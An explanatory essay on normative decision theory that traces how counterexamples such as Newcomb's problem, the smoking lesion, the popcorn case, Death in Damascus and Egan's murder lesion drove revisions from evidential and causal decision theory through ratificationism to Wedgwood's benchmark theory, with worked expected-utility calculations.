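# Counterexamples and revisions in decision theory: why one repair leads to another, and how to judge a repair

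## What is a decision theory, and how can a case count against it?

Decision theory is the study of rational choice under uncertainty. Its normative branch is about what an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants, while psychologists study what people do choose. A particular decision theory is a rule that, for any choice, takes an agent's options, beliefs and values and returns the options it is rational for her to choose. The orthodox rule, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), is to prefer the option with the greatest expected value. Since 1969 philosophers have disagreed about how to compute expected value, and they argue mostly by using cases. Someone describes a choice in which a theory's verdict looks wrong, someone else revises the theory, and soon there is a case against the revised version too.

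### The parts of a decision problem

A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Her *options* are to study or not. The *states* are ways the world might be, exactly one of which is actual. In this case the states are passing and failing, since she doesn't know whether she will pass. An option together with a state gives an *outcome*, such as passing after a month without fun. Her *credences* are her degrees of belief in the states, from 0 to 1, and her *utilities* are numbers that represent how much she wants each outcome.

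A theory that averages over outcomes needs utilities that measure how far apart the outcomes are, not just how they rank. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to work out these distances from a person's attitude to gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. Suppose Cardiff has utility 1 for her and Amsterdam has utility 0. If she is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4 for her. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale.

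Schwarz, in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives the student these utilities:

| | She passes | She fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is better in both columns. An option *dominates* another when it is better in every state, so the student might conclude that she shouldn't study. That is clearly a mistake, because she also has to consider how studying affects her chance of passing. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

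So dominance is a safe guide only when the states are independent of the options. "Independent" can mean either that the choice gives no *evidence* about the state or that it has no *influence* on the state, and each reading leads to a different theory.

### Two formulas for expected utility

Evidential decision theory (EDT), which goes back to Richard Jeffrey's work of 1965, weights each outcome by the probability of the state given the option:

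V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

The sum runs over the states S, and P(S | A) is P(S and A) divided by P(A). This probability is roughly how confident the agent would be in S if she learned that she was going to do A. The option with the highest V is therefore the one she would be gladdest to learn she had chosen, and EDT tells her to choose it.

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses plain probabilities and puts a restriction on the states:

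U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A and S), where the option cannot influence which S is actual

The weights in this formula are the same for every option. Only the restriction on states makes the theory causal, and it rules out "pass" and "fail" as states for the student, since studying influences them. She can't now influence *how* passing depends on studying. Suppose she gives credence 0.2 to passing either way, 0.7 to passing only if she studies, and 0.1 to failing either way. With those as the states, CDT scores studying at 0.1 and not studying at −0.6, the same scores as EDT gives.

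States of this sort come from David Lewis, who called them dependency hypotheses. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, instead weight each act's outcomes by the agent's credence in conditionals of the form "if I were to do A, then S". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the versions of CDT give the same recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold. Those assumptions all hold in the two problems below.

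EDT and CDT also agree in most everyday decisions, because a choice is usually evidence for a state only to the extent that it causes the state. The exceptions are *Newcomb-like problems*, in which one of the agent's options is evidence about a state that it doesn't cause. Two tosses of a coin with an unknown bias are related in the same way. If the first lands heads, that is some evidence that the second will too, although the first toss doesn't affect the second.

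### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the original case, and Nozick (1969) brought it to philosophers' attention in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent stands in front of two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted what she will do. If it predicted that she would take one box, it put the million in the opaque box, and if it predicted that she would take both, it left that box empty. She knows all of this except which prediction it made.

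| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be 99% accurate whichever she chooses, and let her utility be proportional to money. EDT gives:

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

It recommends one-boxing by a wide margin, and it would still recommend one-boxing if the predictor were only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. At accuracy *p*, one-boxing scores 1,000,000*p* and two-boxing scores 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*, so one-boxing scores higher whenever *p* is above 0.5005.

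For CDT, write *q* for the agent's credence that the million is in the box. Nothing she does now can change what is in there, so *q* is the same for both options:

U(one box) = 1,000,000*q*

U(both boxes) = 1,001,000*q* + 1,000 × (1 − *q*) = 1,000,000*q* + 1,000

Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead whatever *q* is, and the predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in the calculation. This is the dominance argument in numerical form, without the student's mistake, because here the choice doesn't influence the states.

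The restriction on states is easy to break by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy redraws Newcomb's problem with "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" as the columns. One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or $0, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither option dominates. Someone who weighted those columns 0.99 and 0.01 in both rows would get EDT's answer from what looks like CDT's formula. But CDT cannot use these columns as states, because the prediction is already in place and the agent's choice influences whether it is right.

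Each side thinks its answer is obvious. One-boxers point out that nearly all previous players who took one box left with a million, while most who took both left with a thousand. Two-boxers ask the agent to imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether she sees a million or nothing. Two-boxers conclude that the agent, who already knows what this better-informed advice would be, should follow it. Schwarz reports that more than fifty years of debate have produced no consensus.

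### A prisoner's dilemma with a near-copy

Predictors of this quality are hard to come by, and one might suspect that the whole disagreement depends on them. The prisoner's dilemma suggests that it doesn't. Two players who can't communicate each choose to cooperate or to defect, with these payoffs to the agent:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

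Defecting dominates. Now suppose the other player is a near-copy of the agent, who thinks so much like her that they will probably choose alike. If the chance of matching choices is *m*, EDT scores cooperating at 2*m* and defecting at 1 × *m* + 3 × (1 − *m*), which is 3 − 2*m*. It therefore recommends cooperating when *m* is above 75%. At 90%, the scores are 1.8 and 1.2. CDT uses the agent's credence *q* that the other player cooperates, which is the same whatever she does. It scores cooperating at 2*q* and defecting at 1 + 2*q*, so it recommends defecting however close the copy is.

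Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two problems differ only in their trappings. In his version of the Prisoners' Dilemma, each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other prisoner declines the thousand. In Newcomb's problem, the agent receives a million if and only if the predictor expects her to decline the thousand. Lewis pointed out that the prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, and that nobody needs to make a prediction at all. It is enough that some process outside the agent's influence has a result that could support a prediction of what she does. One such process is to put a replica of her in a replica of her situation and see what the replica does. A fellow prisoner is such a replica, though usually a rough one.

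Lewis also worked out how reliable the process has to be before the two theories disagree. Let *r* be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. Then EDT recommends declining the thousand when average reliability exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, which is 50.05% in Newcomb's problem. The formula also applies to the case in the table above, which differs only in the size of the sure gain relative to the prize. Defecting is worth 1 extra whatever the other player does, and the other player's cooperation is worth 2, so *r* is 1/2 and the threshold is 75%.

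Some people refuse to trust any intuition about a case as odd as Newcomb's. Lewis answered that prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life. That seems right, but the formula limits how many of them make the two theories conflict. Almost any similarity between the players produces a conflict when the prize is a thousand times the sure gain, but if the prize is only twice the sure gain, the other player has to be a fairly good copy, and most strangers presumably aren't. Lewis, who would take the thousand at any degree of similarity, conceded that the theories don't conflict below the threshold, because both then recommend taking it.

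### Four kinds of complaint

A decision theory is supposed to cover every possible choice, including far-fetched ones, so a single case can in principle show that it is false. But people who present a case against a theory may be objecting to different things.

Critics most often object that the theory gives the *wrong verdict*. Two-boxers cite Newcomb's problem against EDT, and one-boxers cite it against CDT. Such an objection is only as strong as the judgement behind it, so critics look for cases where more people share the judgement. Suppose the predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays $100,000. Under EDT, she should pay. If she saw the contents, she would take both boxes whatever they were, and the predictor would very likely have foreseen that, so being shown the contents is worth only about $11,000 under EDT. Paying to stay ignorant and then one-boxing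 is worth $890,000. Brian Skyrms noted this consequence in 1982. Some people who are drawn to one-boxing will object to paying a large sum to avoid free and relevant information.

A theory can also give no verdict. Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT uses the agent's credences in conditionals such as "if I were to toss this coin, it would land heads". If she never tosses the coin, perhaps neither this conditional nor the matching one about tails is true. Her credences in the two then don't add up to 1, and the formula can't produce a sensible average. Infinite utilities cause similar trouble. Alan Hájek and Harris Nover described options that have no expected utility, because the sum depends on the arbitrary order in which one adds up the outcomes. A critic can make this kind of objection without having an opinion about which choice is right.

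*Poor payoff* is the complaint that people who follow the theory end up worse off than people who don't. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. Causal theorists accept the figures but deny that they show anything about rationality, because most two-boxers already had an empty box in front of them when they chose.

Finally, a theory's advice may *undermine itself* once the agent accepts it. Schwarz has an example with three boxes, of which the agent may take one. A demon has predicted her choice and filled the boxes to suit:

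| | Demon predicted red | Demon predicted green | Demon predicted transparent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If she thinks the three predictions equally likely, CDT scores red at about £103 and the other two at £100, so she decides on red. But if she regards the demon as infallible, deciding on red makes her sure that it predicted red, and in that column green pays more. So she switches to green, becomes sure that it predicted green, and finds that the transparent box is best in that column. She then switches to the transparent box and can stop there, because all three boxes pay £100 if the demon predicted that choice. CDT's formula stayed the same throughout, and only her evidence changed, because she followed the formula.

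One possible repair is to require agents to choose only options that still look best on the supposition that they have chosen them. In the three-box case, this means taking the transparent box and getting £100, while an agent who ignored the amendment and took red would get £120. The repair therefore removes the instability but is open to the complaint about payoffs. It does worse in a case of Gibbard and Harper's, in which a man knows that Death has an appointment with him at midnight. He can spend the night in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death is very good at predicting where he will be. Whichever city he chooses, he then has reason to think that the other would have been safer. Neither option passes the test, so if those are his only options, the amended rule does not recommend either city.

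### What a revision has to do

A revision has to handle the case that prompted it, which is easy, since anyone can add a clause to a rule saying what to do in one particular case. It also has to keep the verdicts that supported the old theory. A replacement for EDT must still recommend that the student study, and a replacement for CDT meant to convince two-boxers must still recommend taking both boxes. This requirement makes Andy Egan's 2007 cases hard to answer. In those cases, the act that CDT recommends is itself evidence that the act will turn out badly, and many people want to change CDT's verdict there but keep its verdict in Newcomb's problem. The revision should also give an answer wherever its predecessor did, and there should be a reason for the change that would make sense to someone who had never heard of the counterexample.

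Few proposals have managed all of this at once. A decision theory is a general rule, so a change that fixes one case also changes how the rule compares options in many other cases that nobody had in mind. Sooner or later someone finds a bad verdict in one of them. Often the older theory got that case right, or the new objection is of a different kind from the one the revision was meant to answer.

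## How did counterexamples lead from evidential to causal theory, and on to ratifiability?

Fewer people are happy with EDT's verdict in medical versions of Newcomb's problem than in the original. Egan (2005), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, reports that such cases converted many philosophers to CDT, himself included. He then argues that CDT has equally bad counterexamples.

### The smoking lesion

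Susan is deciding whether to smoke. In her world, smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, and the two are correlated only because a lesion tends to cause both. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than nonsmokers, and the same is true among people without it. Susan would rather smoke, whether or not she is going to get cancer. Egan thinks it is clear that she should.

To apply EDT to this case, suppose that smoking has a utility of 10 for her and cancer has a utility of −100, and that half the people with the lesion get cancer and nobody else does. Her credence that she has the lesion is 0.2. It would be 0.8 if she learned that she was going to smoke, and 0.1 if she learned that she wasn't.

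V(smoke) = 10 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = −30

V(abstain) = −0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = −5

So EDT recommends abstaining. CDT uses 0.2 for both options, because smoking has no effect on whether she has the lesion:

U(smoke) = 10 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 0

U(abstain) = −0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = −10

Lewis objected that EDT endorses "an irrational policy of managing the news". Abstaining would give Susan good news about her brain, but it wouldn't change whether she has the lesion, so she would only miss out on smoking.

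Abstainers in this story do better on average than smokers, just as one-boxers do better than two-boxers. That seems a poor reason to abstain, since the abstainers were healthier to begin with. A one-boxer who argues from average payoffs therefore has to explain why the argument supports one-boxing but not abstaining.

Philosophers who agreed that Susan should smoke had three options. They could argue that EDT, properly applied, recommends smoking, change EDT's rule without mentioning causes, or write causation into the rule. Causal theory, which took the third option, was in print by 1978. The other two options appealed partly because they avoided causation. Some philosophers distrusted causation because nobody had defined it in terms of anything observable, while others, including Jeffrey, just wanted a more economical theory.

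### The tickle defence

The lesion presumably makes people smoke by making them want to. If so, Susan can notice the craving (the "tickle") before she decides, and the craving already gives her all the evidence about the lesion that smoking would. Suppose the craving raises her credence in the lesion to 0.8. That credence then stays at 0.8 whether or not she smokes, so V(smoke) is −30 and V(abstain) is −40, and EDT recommends smoking.

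Ellery Eells turned this into a general defence of EDT in the early 1980s. An agent's beliefs and desires cause her choice, and in Newcomb's problem they also cause the prediction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, knowing about a common cause "screens off" the evidence that one of its effects provides about another, so if C causes both S and E, then P(E | C and S) = P(E | C). An agent who knows her own beliefs and desires therefore learns nothing more about the prediction from her choice. EDT then recommends taking both boxes, even though its rule doesn't mention causation.

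This works only for agents who know their own beliefs and desires. Chappell (2008), in the blog post *Problems for Decision Theories*, objects that a fully general theory should also apply to people with introspective blocks, and Eells himself thought a theory should ideally cover less sophisticated agents.

In *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986), Sobel raises a more damaging objection, because it applies even to an agent with perfect self-knowledge. He considers a version of the defence in which the agent calculates the values of her options, notices which one she is leaning towards, treats that leaning as new evidence, and recalculates until nothing changes. Eells argued that her acts would then be probabilistically independent of everything they don't cause. Sobel grants this for the sake of argument and describes a case in which she still does the wrong thing.

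A woman at the cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. She is also nearly sure that the cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too fast for anyone to notice it consciously, when and only when there is popcorn to sell. She thinks herself highly suggestible, and expects to go for popcorn only if the signal has influenced her. Sobel ranks the outcomes without numbers, but these would fit:

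| | Popcorn | No popcorn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go | 10 | −10 |
| Stay | −5 | 0 |

Going would be a near-certain sign of popcorn, so V(go) is close to 10, while V(stay) is close to 0. But she is nearly sure that there is no popcorn, so U(go) is close to −10, and she should stay in her seat.

Suppose she deliberates in Eells's way. EDT favours going, so she leans towards going. She takes this as a sign of popcorn, which makes going look better still. By the end she is sure that she will go and that there is popcorn. Her act now gives her no further evidence about the popcorn, as Eells promised, but she had excellent reason to think the counter was empty, and only her own reasoning has changed her mind. A defender of Eells could say that she ought to realise this and stop treating her leaning as an effect of the signal. That may well be right, but then the defence requires her to know why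 she has each inclination as well as that she has it.

According to Sobel, people had overlooked such cases because they concentrated on Newcomb's problem, where one option dominates. When an option dominates, making the states independent of the acts guarantees the right answer, whatever credences the agent ends up with. Neither option dominates in the popcorn problem, so the agent's final credences matter, and they are wrong.

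### Jeffrey's ratifiability requirement

Jeffrey, whose theory all this was about, tried changing the rule. Suppose that the agent has finally decided on option A, and write A* for that decision. A is *ratifiable* if, given A*, carrying it out has at least as high an expected value as doing anything else would:

V(A | A*) ≥ V(B | A*) for every alternative B

Jeffrey's rule was to make only ratifiable decisions. He put it "romantically" as "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

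The definition separates a decision from the act that normally follows it. Here is Jeffrey's prisoner's dilemma, with minus the years in prison as utilities:

| | Other confesses | Other stays silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confess | −4 | 0 |
| Stay silent | −10 | −1 |

If the prisoners think alike, EDT recommends silence, because silence is a sign of −1 and confession is a sign of −4. Jeffrey thought this was bad advice. A prisoner who has decided to confess is nearly sure that the other has too. If she somehow failed to carry out her decision, she would learn nothing more about him, so she compares −4 for confessing with −10 for silence and sticks with confessing. If she has decided on silence, she compares −1 for silence with 0 for confessing and wants to switch, so only confessing is ratifiable. For the same reason, the rule recommends smoking to Susan and two-boxing in Newcomb's problem,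 still without mentioning causes.

Jeffrey defended the proposal in 1981 but soon gave up on it. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, in 1983, he wrote that it gives the right solutions in many "(alas! not all)" of the troublesome cases, an aside that Sobel thinks he inserted just before the book went to press. The problem was a variant, suggested by Bas van Fraassen, in which whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out a decision to confess would probably stop the other too. If a prisoner decides to confess but fails to, that is evidence that both will stay silent, which is worth −1 rather than −10. Confessing is therefore no longer ratifiable but staying silent is, so the new rule gives the same answer as the old one.

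Sobel doubts that the variant is plausible. Things like strokes and passing trucks stop people from doing what they have finally decided to do, and it would be odd to expect these to stop both prisoners or neither. But the popcorn problem gives him a more natural case of the same kind. If the woman decides to stay and then finds herself going anyway, the obvious explanation is that the signal has influenced her, so going would still be a sign of popcorn. Staying therefore isn't ratifiable. Going is, because once she has decided to go she is nearly sure that there is popcorn.

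### Putting causation into the formula

The causal repair began in 1972, when Robert Stalnaker wrote to Lewis suggesting the conditionals that Gibbard and Harper later used in their version of CDT. Susan's credence in "if I smoked, I would have the lesion" equals her credence that she has the lesion.

Conditionals of this kind cause difficulties for chancy acts such as tossing a coin, and Skyrms found a formula that doesn't need them. He divided the facts into those that the agent cannot influence, K, and those that she may influence, C:

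U(A) = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(C | K and A) × u(C and K and A)]

In Susan's case, K specifies whether she has the lesion and C specifies whether she gets cancer. The inner sum gives the value of each act under each K. If she has the lesion, smoking is worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40, and abstaining is worth −50. If she doesn't, smoking is worth 10 and abstaining 0. Weighting these by 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0 for smoking and −10 for abstaining, as before. The inner sum uses the same kind of conditional probability as EDT, so studying still gets credit for raising a student's chances. Only the outer weights are independent of what the agent does. Lewis's formula has the same outer sum, taken over dependency hypotheses, and is equivalent to Skyrms's if we can expand Lewis's utilities as in Skyrms's inner sum.

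Causal theory gives the right answers for Susan, the prisoners and the popcorn, and it doesn't require anyone to be good at introspection. But it makes causal influence part of the theory of rational choice, which Jeffrey had hoped to avoid. The outer weights are the agent's credences while she is still undecided, so the calculation leaves out anything she would learn from her own decision, as it should in Susan's case.

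### Death in Damascus

It is less clear what a decision theory should recommend in Gibbard and Harper's case of the man who has an appointment with Death. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) quotes their version, in which Death works from an appointment book compiled weeks ago from highly reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book names the city he is in.

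Suppose survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the book is 90% reliable for either city. Once the man has decided on Aleppo, he is 90% confident that the book names Aleppo, so going there scores 0.1 and staying in Damascus scores 0.9. Deciding on Damascus reverses the numbers, so neither city is ratifiable. Under CDT, he should at each moment choose the city he thinks the book is less likely to name, but that verdict changes as soon as he starts to act on it.

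William Harper suggested in 1986 that the man should toss a coin. If Death can't predict how the coin will land, then given that the man will toss it, the book is equally likely to name either city and every option scores 0.5. No option scores higher than tossing the coin, so tossing it is ratifiable. Paul Weirich had already described a version in which the coin doesn't help, because Death would notice it and find the man wherever he was. Armendt thinks that banning coins artificially restricts the man's options, but he is also wary of "solving" a decision problem by adding an option to it, which seems fair.

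This case need not show that CDT gives bad advice, because the cities are alike and EDT has no preference between them either. It does count against the view that a rational choice must always be ratifiable, since the man has to choose a city and neither choice is ratifiable. Reed Richter removed the symmetry in 1984 by making Damascus slightly the better place to be. Egan's cases are much more lopsided, since one option is safe and another is probably disastrous for anyone who takes it.

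### The psychopath button and the murder lesion

Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them, but he would far rather live alongside psychopaths than die, and he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button. Before he decides, he presumably thinks he is not a psychopath. Pressing can't turn him into one, so CDT uses his present low credence that he is one and recommends pressing. Nearly everyone Egan asked thought pressing would be irrational.

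Egan's other main case is easier to calculate. Mary is considering whether to shoot Alfred. She has trained, the gun is good, and she thinks that she would probably hit him. But a certain lesion tends to cause both attempts at murder and bad aim at the critical moment. Most people who shoot have the lesion, so most of them miss, and Alfred reacts badly to failed attempts on his life. Egan set the utilities at 10 for a hit, −10 for a miss and 0 for not shooting. James Joyce, who defends CDT, uses a variant in which shooting with the lesion is worth −30, shooting without it is worth 10, and refraining is worth 0. Give Mary the same credences as Susan had: 0.2 that she has the lesion, 0.8 given that she shoots, and 0.1 given that she refrains. Then:

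U(shoot) = 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = +2

V(shoot) = 0.8 × (−30) + 0.2 × 10 = −22

Refraining scores 0 on both formulas, so CDT recommends shooting and EDT recommends refraining. The credences are the same as in the smoking lesion, and so are the two formulas, but EDT now seems to have the better answer. The reason is in the payoffs:

| | Lesion | No lesion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Susan smokes | −40 | 10 |
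| Susan abstains | −50 | 0 |
| Mary shoots | −30 | 10 |
| Mary refrains | 0 | 0 |

Susan's lesion harms her whatever she does, and smoking is better by 10 whether or not she has it, whereas Mary's lesion harms her only if she shoots. The probability that she has the lesion therefore matters a great deal to Mary, and shooting is the best evidence she could have that she does. CDT ignores the evidence her act provides, just as it does for Susan. According to Egan, this is why CDT gives the right answer about smoking and the wrong answer about shooting.

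Egan concedes that some people don't find it clearly irrational for Mary to shoot, but says he needs only one of his two cases to work. Both involve killing, so moral reluctance could explain some of the intuition against CDT's advice. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Chappell gives a version in which nobody dies. In it, most people who decide to watch television have a condition that makes television turn their brains to mush, and most people who don't watch are free of it. Someone who hasn't yet decided thinks she is probably free of it too, so CDT advises her to watch, which still looks like bad advice.

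Egan also has cases about fate. If a reliable oracle predicts that a rabid dog will bite you, you should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes. Poisoning the neighbours' dogs is a waste of effort, but CDT may recommend it to someone who thinks, before deciding, that it would prevent the bite. A time traveller who wants to rescue a document from the library of Alexandria should smuggle it out rather than try to prevent a fire he knows took place.

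Egan concludes that, between two options, it is irrational to choose the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome, except when an unlikely success would be valuable enough. While Mary is undecided, she doesn't expect shooting to cause the worse outcome, because she gives herself an 80% chance of being free of the lesion. She expects it only once she believes she is about to shoot. So this principle counts against CDT only if we should judge her by her later credences. Joyce and Armendt reply that CDT, applied with those credences, no longer recommends shooting.

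### Lexical ratificationism

Egan's principle is close to a ratifiability test. If Susan decides to smoke, her credence in the lesion rises to 0.8, but smoking still has a higher expected utility than abstaining (−30 against −40), so she has no reason to change her mind. If Mary decides to shoot, the expected utility of shooting falls to −22, and she wishes she had decided otherwise. Jeffrey's test can therefore be combined naturally with CDT by replacing V with causal expected utility, U. An option is then ratifiable if, supposing the agent has decided on it, no alternative has a higher U. This version also handles van Fraassen's prisoners. A slip between decision and act might be evidence about the other prisoner, but such evidence doesn't count in CDT, so confessing is ratifiable, with a U of −4 against −10 for not confessing.

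Refraining isn't ratifiable for Mary either. If she decides to refrain, her credence in the lesion falls to 0.1, and shooting now scores 0.1 × (−30) + 0.9 × 10 = +6. Paul is in the same position. As Schwarz puts it, the more an agent is inclined towards either option in the button case, the more she should be inclined towards the other. A rule that allowed only ratifiable options would rule out both shooting and refraining, but Egan wants a theory on which refraining is rational.

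So he considered *lexical ratificationism*. On this rule, the agent must choose a ratifiable option if there is one, and she uses EDT to decide if there are several or none. ("Lexical" refers to dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.) In Newcomb's problem only two-boxing is ratifiable, and in the smoking lesion only smoking is, so the rule agrees with CDT in both. Mary has no ratifiable option, so she follows EDT and refrains, since refraining has the higher expected value (0 against −22). Paul likewise does not press the button.

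This covers every case that had caused trouble for EDT or CDT so far in Egan's paper. It is also a little suspicious, because the sequence began with the complaint that EDT recommends managing the news, and EDT is now used to settle exactly those cases where no option is ratifiable. Someone who thinks managing the news is irrational for Susan will want to know why it becomes rational for Mary, and the instability of both of Mary's options doesn't obviously explain it.

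The popcorn problem, which was about twenty years old by then, also causes trouble for the rule. With causal utilities, both of the woman's options are ratifiable. If she decides to go to the counter, she is nearly sure that there is popcorn and is glad to be going. If she decides to stay, she is nearly sure that there is none and is glad to be staying. The rule then uses EDT to choose between the two options, and EDT ranks going higher. Using CDT to rank ratifiable options, and EDT only when no option is ratifiable, would avoid this, but it wouldn't help with the case that made Egan reject the rule.

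### Three ways of smoking, or not

Anil Gupta supplied that case. A man can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes, or not smoke. Because of the way various lesions are distributed, people who smoke cigars would mostly have been better off with cigarettes, and worse off not smoking at all. People who smoke cigarettes would mostly have been better off with cigars, and again worse off not smoking. Non-smokers are mostly best off as they are. Egan describes the case through these comparisons, and the following numbers are one way to fill them in:

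| | Has the typical cigar smoker's lesion | Has the typical cigarette smoker's lesion | Has the typical non-smoker's lesion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cigars | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Cigarettes | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| No smoking | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose that each choice is a nearly certain sign of the matching lesion. If the man decides on either cigars or cigarettes, the other looks better. Not smoking is the only ratifiable option, so lexical ratificationism recommends it. But a man who is torn between cigars and cigarettes seems to know for certain that he shouldn't give up both. On these numbers, smokers of either kind end up with about 5, while people who follow the rule end up with about 1.

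How bad this verdict is depends on the size of the payoffs as well as on the comparisons. If the 1 in the bottom corner were 20, non-smokers would do far better than anyone else, EDT would also recommend not smoking, and few people would find that absurd. The counterexample is convincing when the stable option is poor, and the rule can't take this into account because it discards the unratifiable options before comparing how well people who choose them do.

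Chappell defended the rule with an argument that he credited to someone called Helen. The evidence has to come from the man's final decision, not his first inclination. If an inclination towards cigars were enough, he could notice it and switch to cigarettes with no further trouble. If lexical ratificationism persuades him not to smoke, his decision is strong evidence that he has the non-smoker's lesion, and not smoking really is best for him. Egan answered that a decision theory should also tell us when to criticise other people's choices. It would be bizarre to tell a man who has chosen cigars that he should have given up smoking, when his choice suggests that giving up would have harmed him. Chappell concluded that nobody can offer third-person advice in such cases until the decision has been made, and that the rule is exactly right for first-person guidance.

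Helen's argument shows that a man who follows the rule will have no reason to regret it afterwards. But this is true of any ratifiable option by definition, however poor, so it can't show that he was right to prefer 1 to 5.

Egan concluded that Gupta's cases refute every form of ratificationism, and he wrote that he wished he had another theory to offer. Other philosophers have been less pessimistic. In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood designed his benchmark theory to stay as close as possible to CDT while accommodating Egan's cases. In *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023) still defends a minimal version of ratificationism in cases where gathering free evidence is itself a symptom of something the agent can't influence.

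### What each change kept and gave up

With the numbers used above, and with the smoker in Gupta's case initially thinking the three lesions equally likely, the rules compare as follows:

| | Smoking lesion | Popcorn | Murder lesion | Three smoking options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Answer the critics want* | smoke | stay | refrain | don't give up both |
| EDT | abstain | go | refrain | cigars or cigarettes |
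| Jeffrey's ratifiability | smoke | go | no answer | give up both |
| CDT | smoke | stay | shoot | cigars or cigarettes |
| Lexical ratificationism | smoke | go | refrain | give up both |

The tickle defence has no row in the table because it leaves EDT's formula unchanged. It keeps the theory free of causal notions and lets EDT recommend that Susan smoke, but only if she knows her own beliefs and desires, and it doesn't correct EDT's answer in the popcorn case. Jeffrey's rule also avoids causal notions, but it doesn't give an answer in every case. CDT does, and it is the only rule in the table that gets the popcorn case right. But it loses EDT's verdict about Mary, which nobody had considered an advantage of EDT until Egan described the case. Lexical ratificationism recovers that verdict and keeps CDT's answer about Susan, but it gets the popcorn case wrong, as EDT does, and also Gupta's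 case, which plain EDT gets right.

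## What happened to the theories proposed after Egan's counterexamples?

Wedgwood thought that CDT and EDT each had half of the theory Egan was looking for. The principle behind his benchmark theory comes from *The Lord of the Rings*, where Frodo wishes he lived in better times and Gandalf answers that people can't choose their time, only how to use it. For Wedgwood, this "time" is the state of the world that the agent can't influence. She may wish for a nicer state, but all that matters to her choice is how her options compare with one another within the state she is actually in.

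CDT already respects this principle. If we add a million to every outcome in one state, the causal expected utility of every option rises by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. EDT violates it because it assesses the probabilities of the states separately for each option. An option can therefore rank higher because choosing it is evidence of a good state, which is why EDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

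Wedgwood keeps EDT's conditional probabilities and defends them with an analogy to belief. "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" may be very probable on someone's evidence, but she can't rationally believe it, since it would be false if she did. He argues that we should likewise judge a choice by what is probable given that we make it. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because believing the sentence *makes* it false, whereas shooting doesn't give Mary a lesion. A causal theorist can therefore accept the point about belief and still use unconditional probabilities for Mary.

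### How benchmark theory works

For each state S, take the average utility of the available options in that state. This is the benchmark, b(S). An option's score is how far it is expected to land above or below the benchmark, given that the agent chooses it:

Score(A) = Σ P(S | A) × [u(A and S) − b(S)]

In Newcomb's problem, the benchmarks are 1,000,500 if the million is there and 500 if it isn't. Two-boxing is 500 above the benchmark in both states and one-boxing is 500 below, so two-boxing scores higher however accurate the predictor is. Likewise, in Susan's case, smoking is 5 above the benchmark whether or not she has the lesion, and abstaining is 5 below.

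For Mary, the benchmarks are −15 with the lesion and 5 without it:

| | Lesion | No lesion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shoot | −15 | +5 |
| Refrain | +15 | −5 |

With the same credences as before:

Score(shoot) = 0.8 × (−15) + 0.2 × 5 = −11

Score(refrain) = 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3

So she should refrain. Wedgwood set out to get this verdict, and he got it with one formula, without a clause that applies EDT to the difficult cases.

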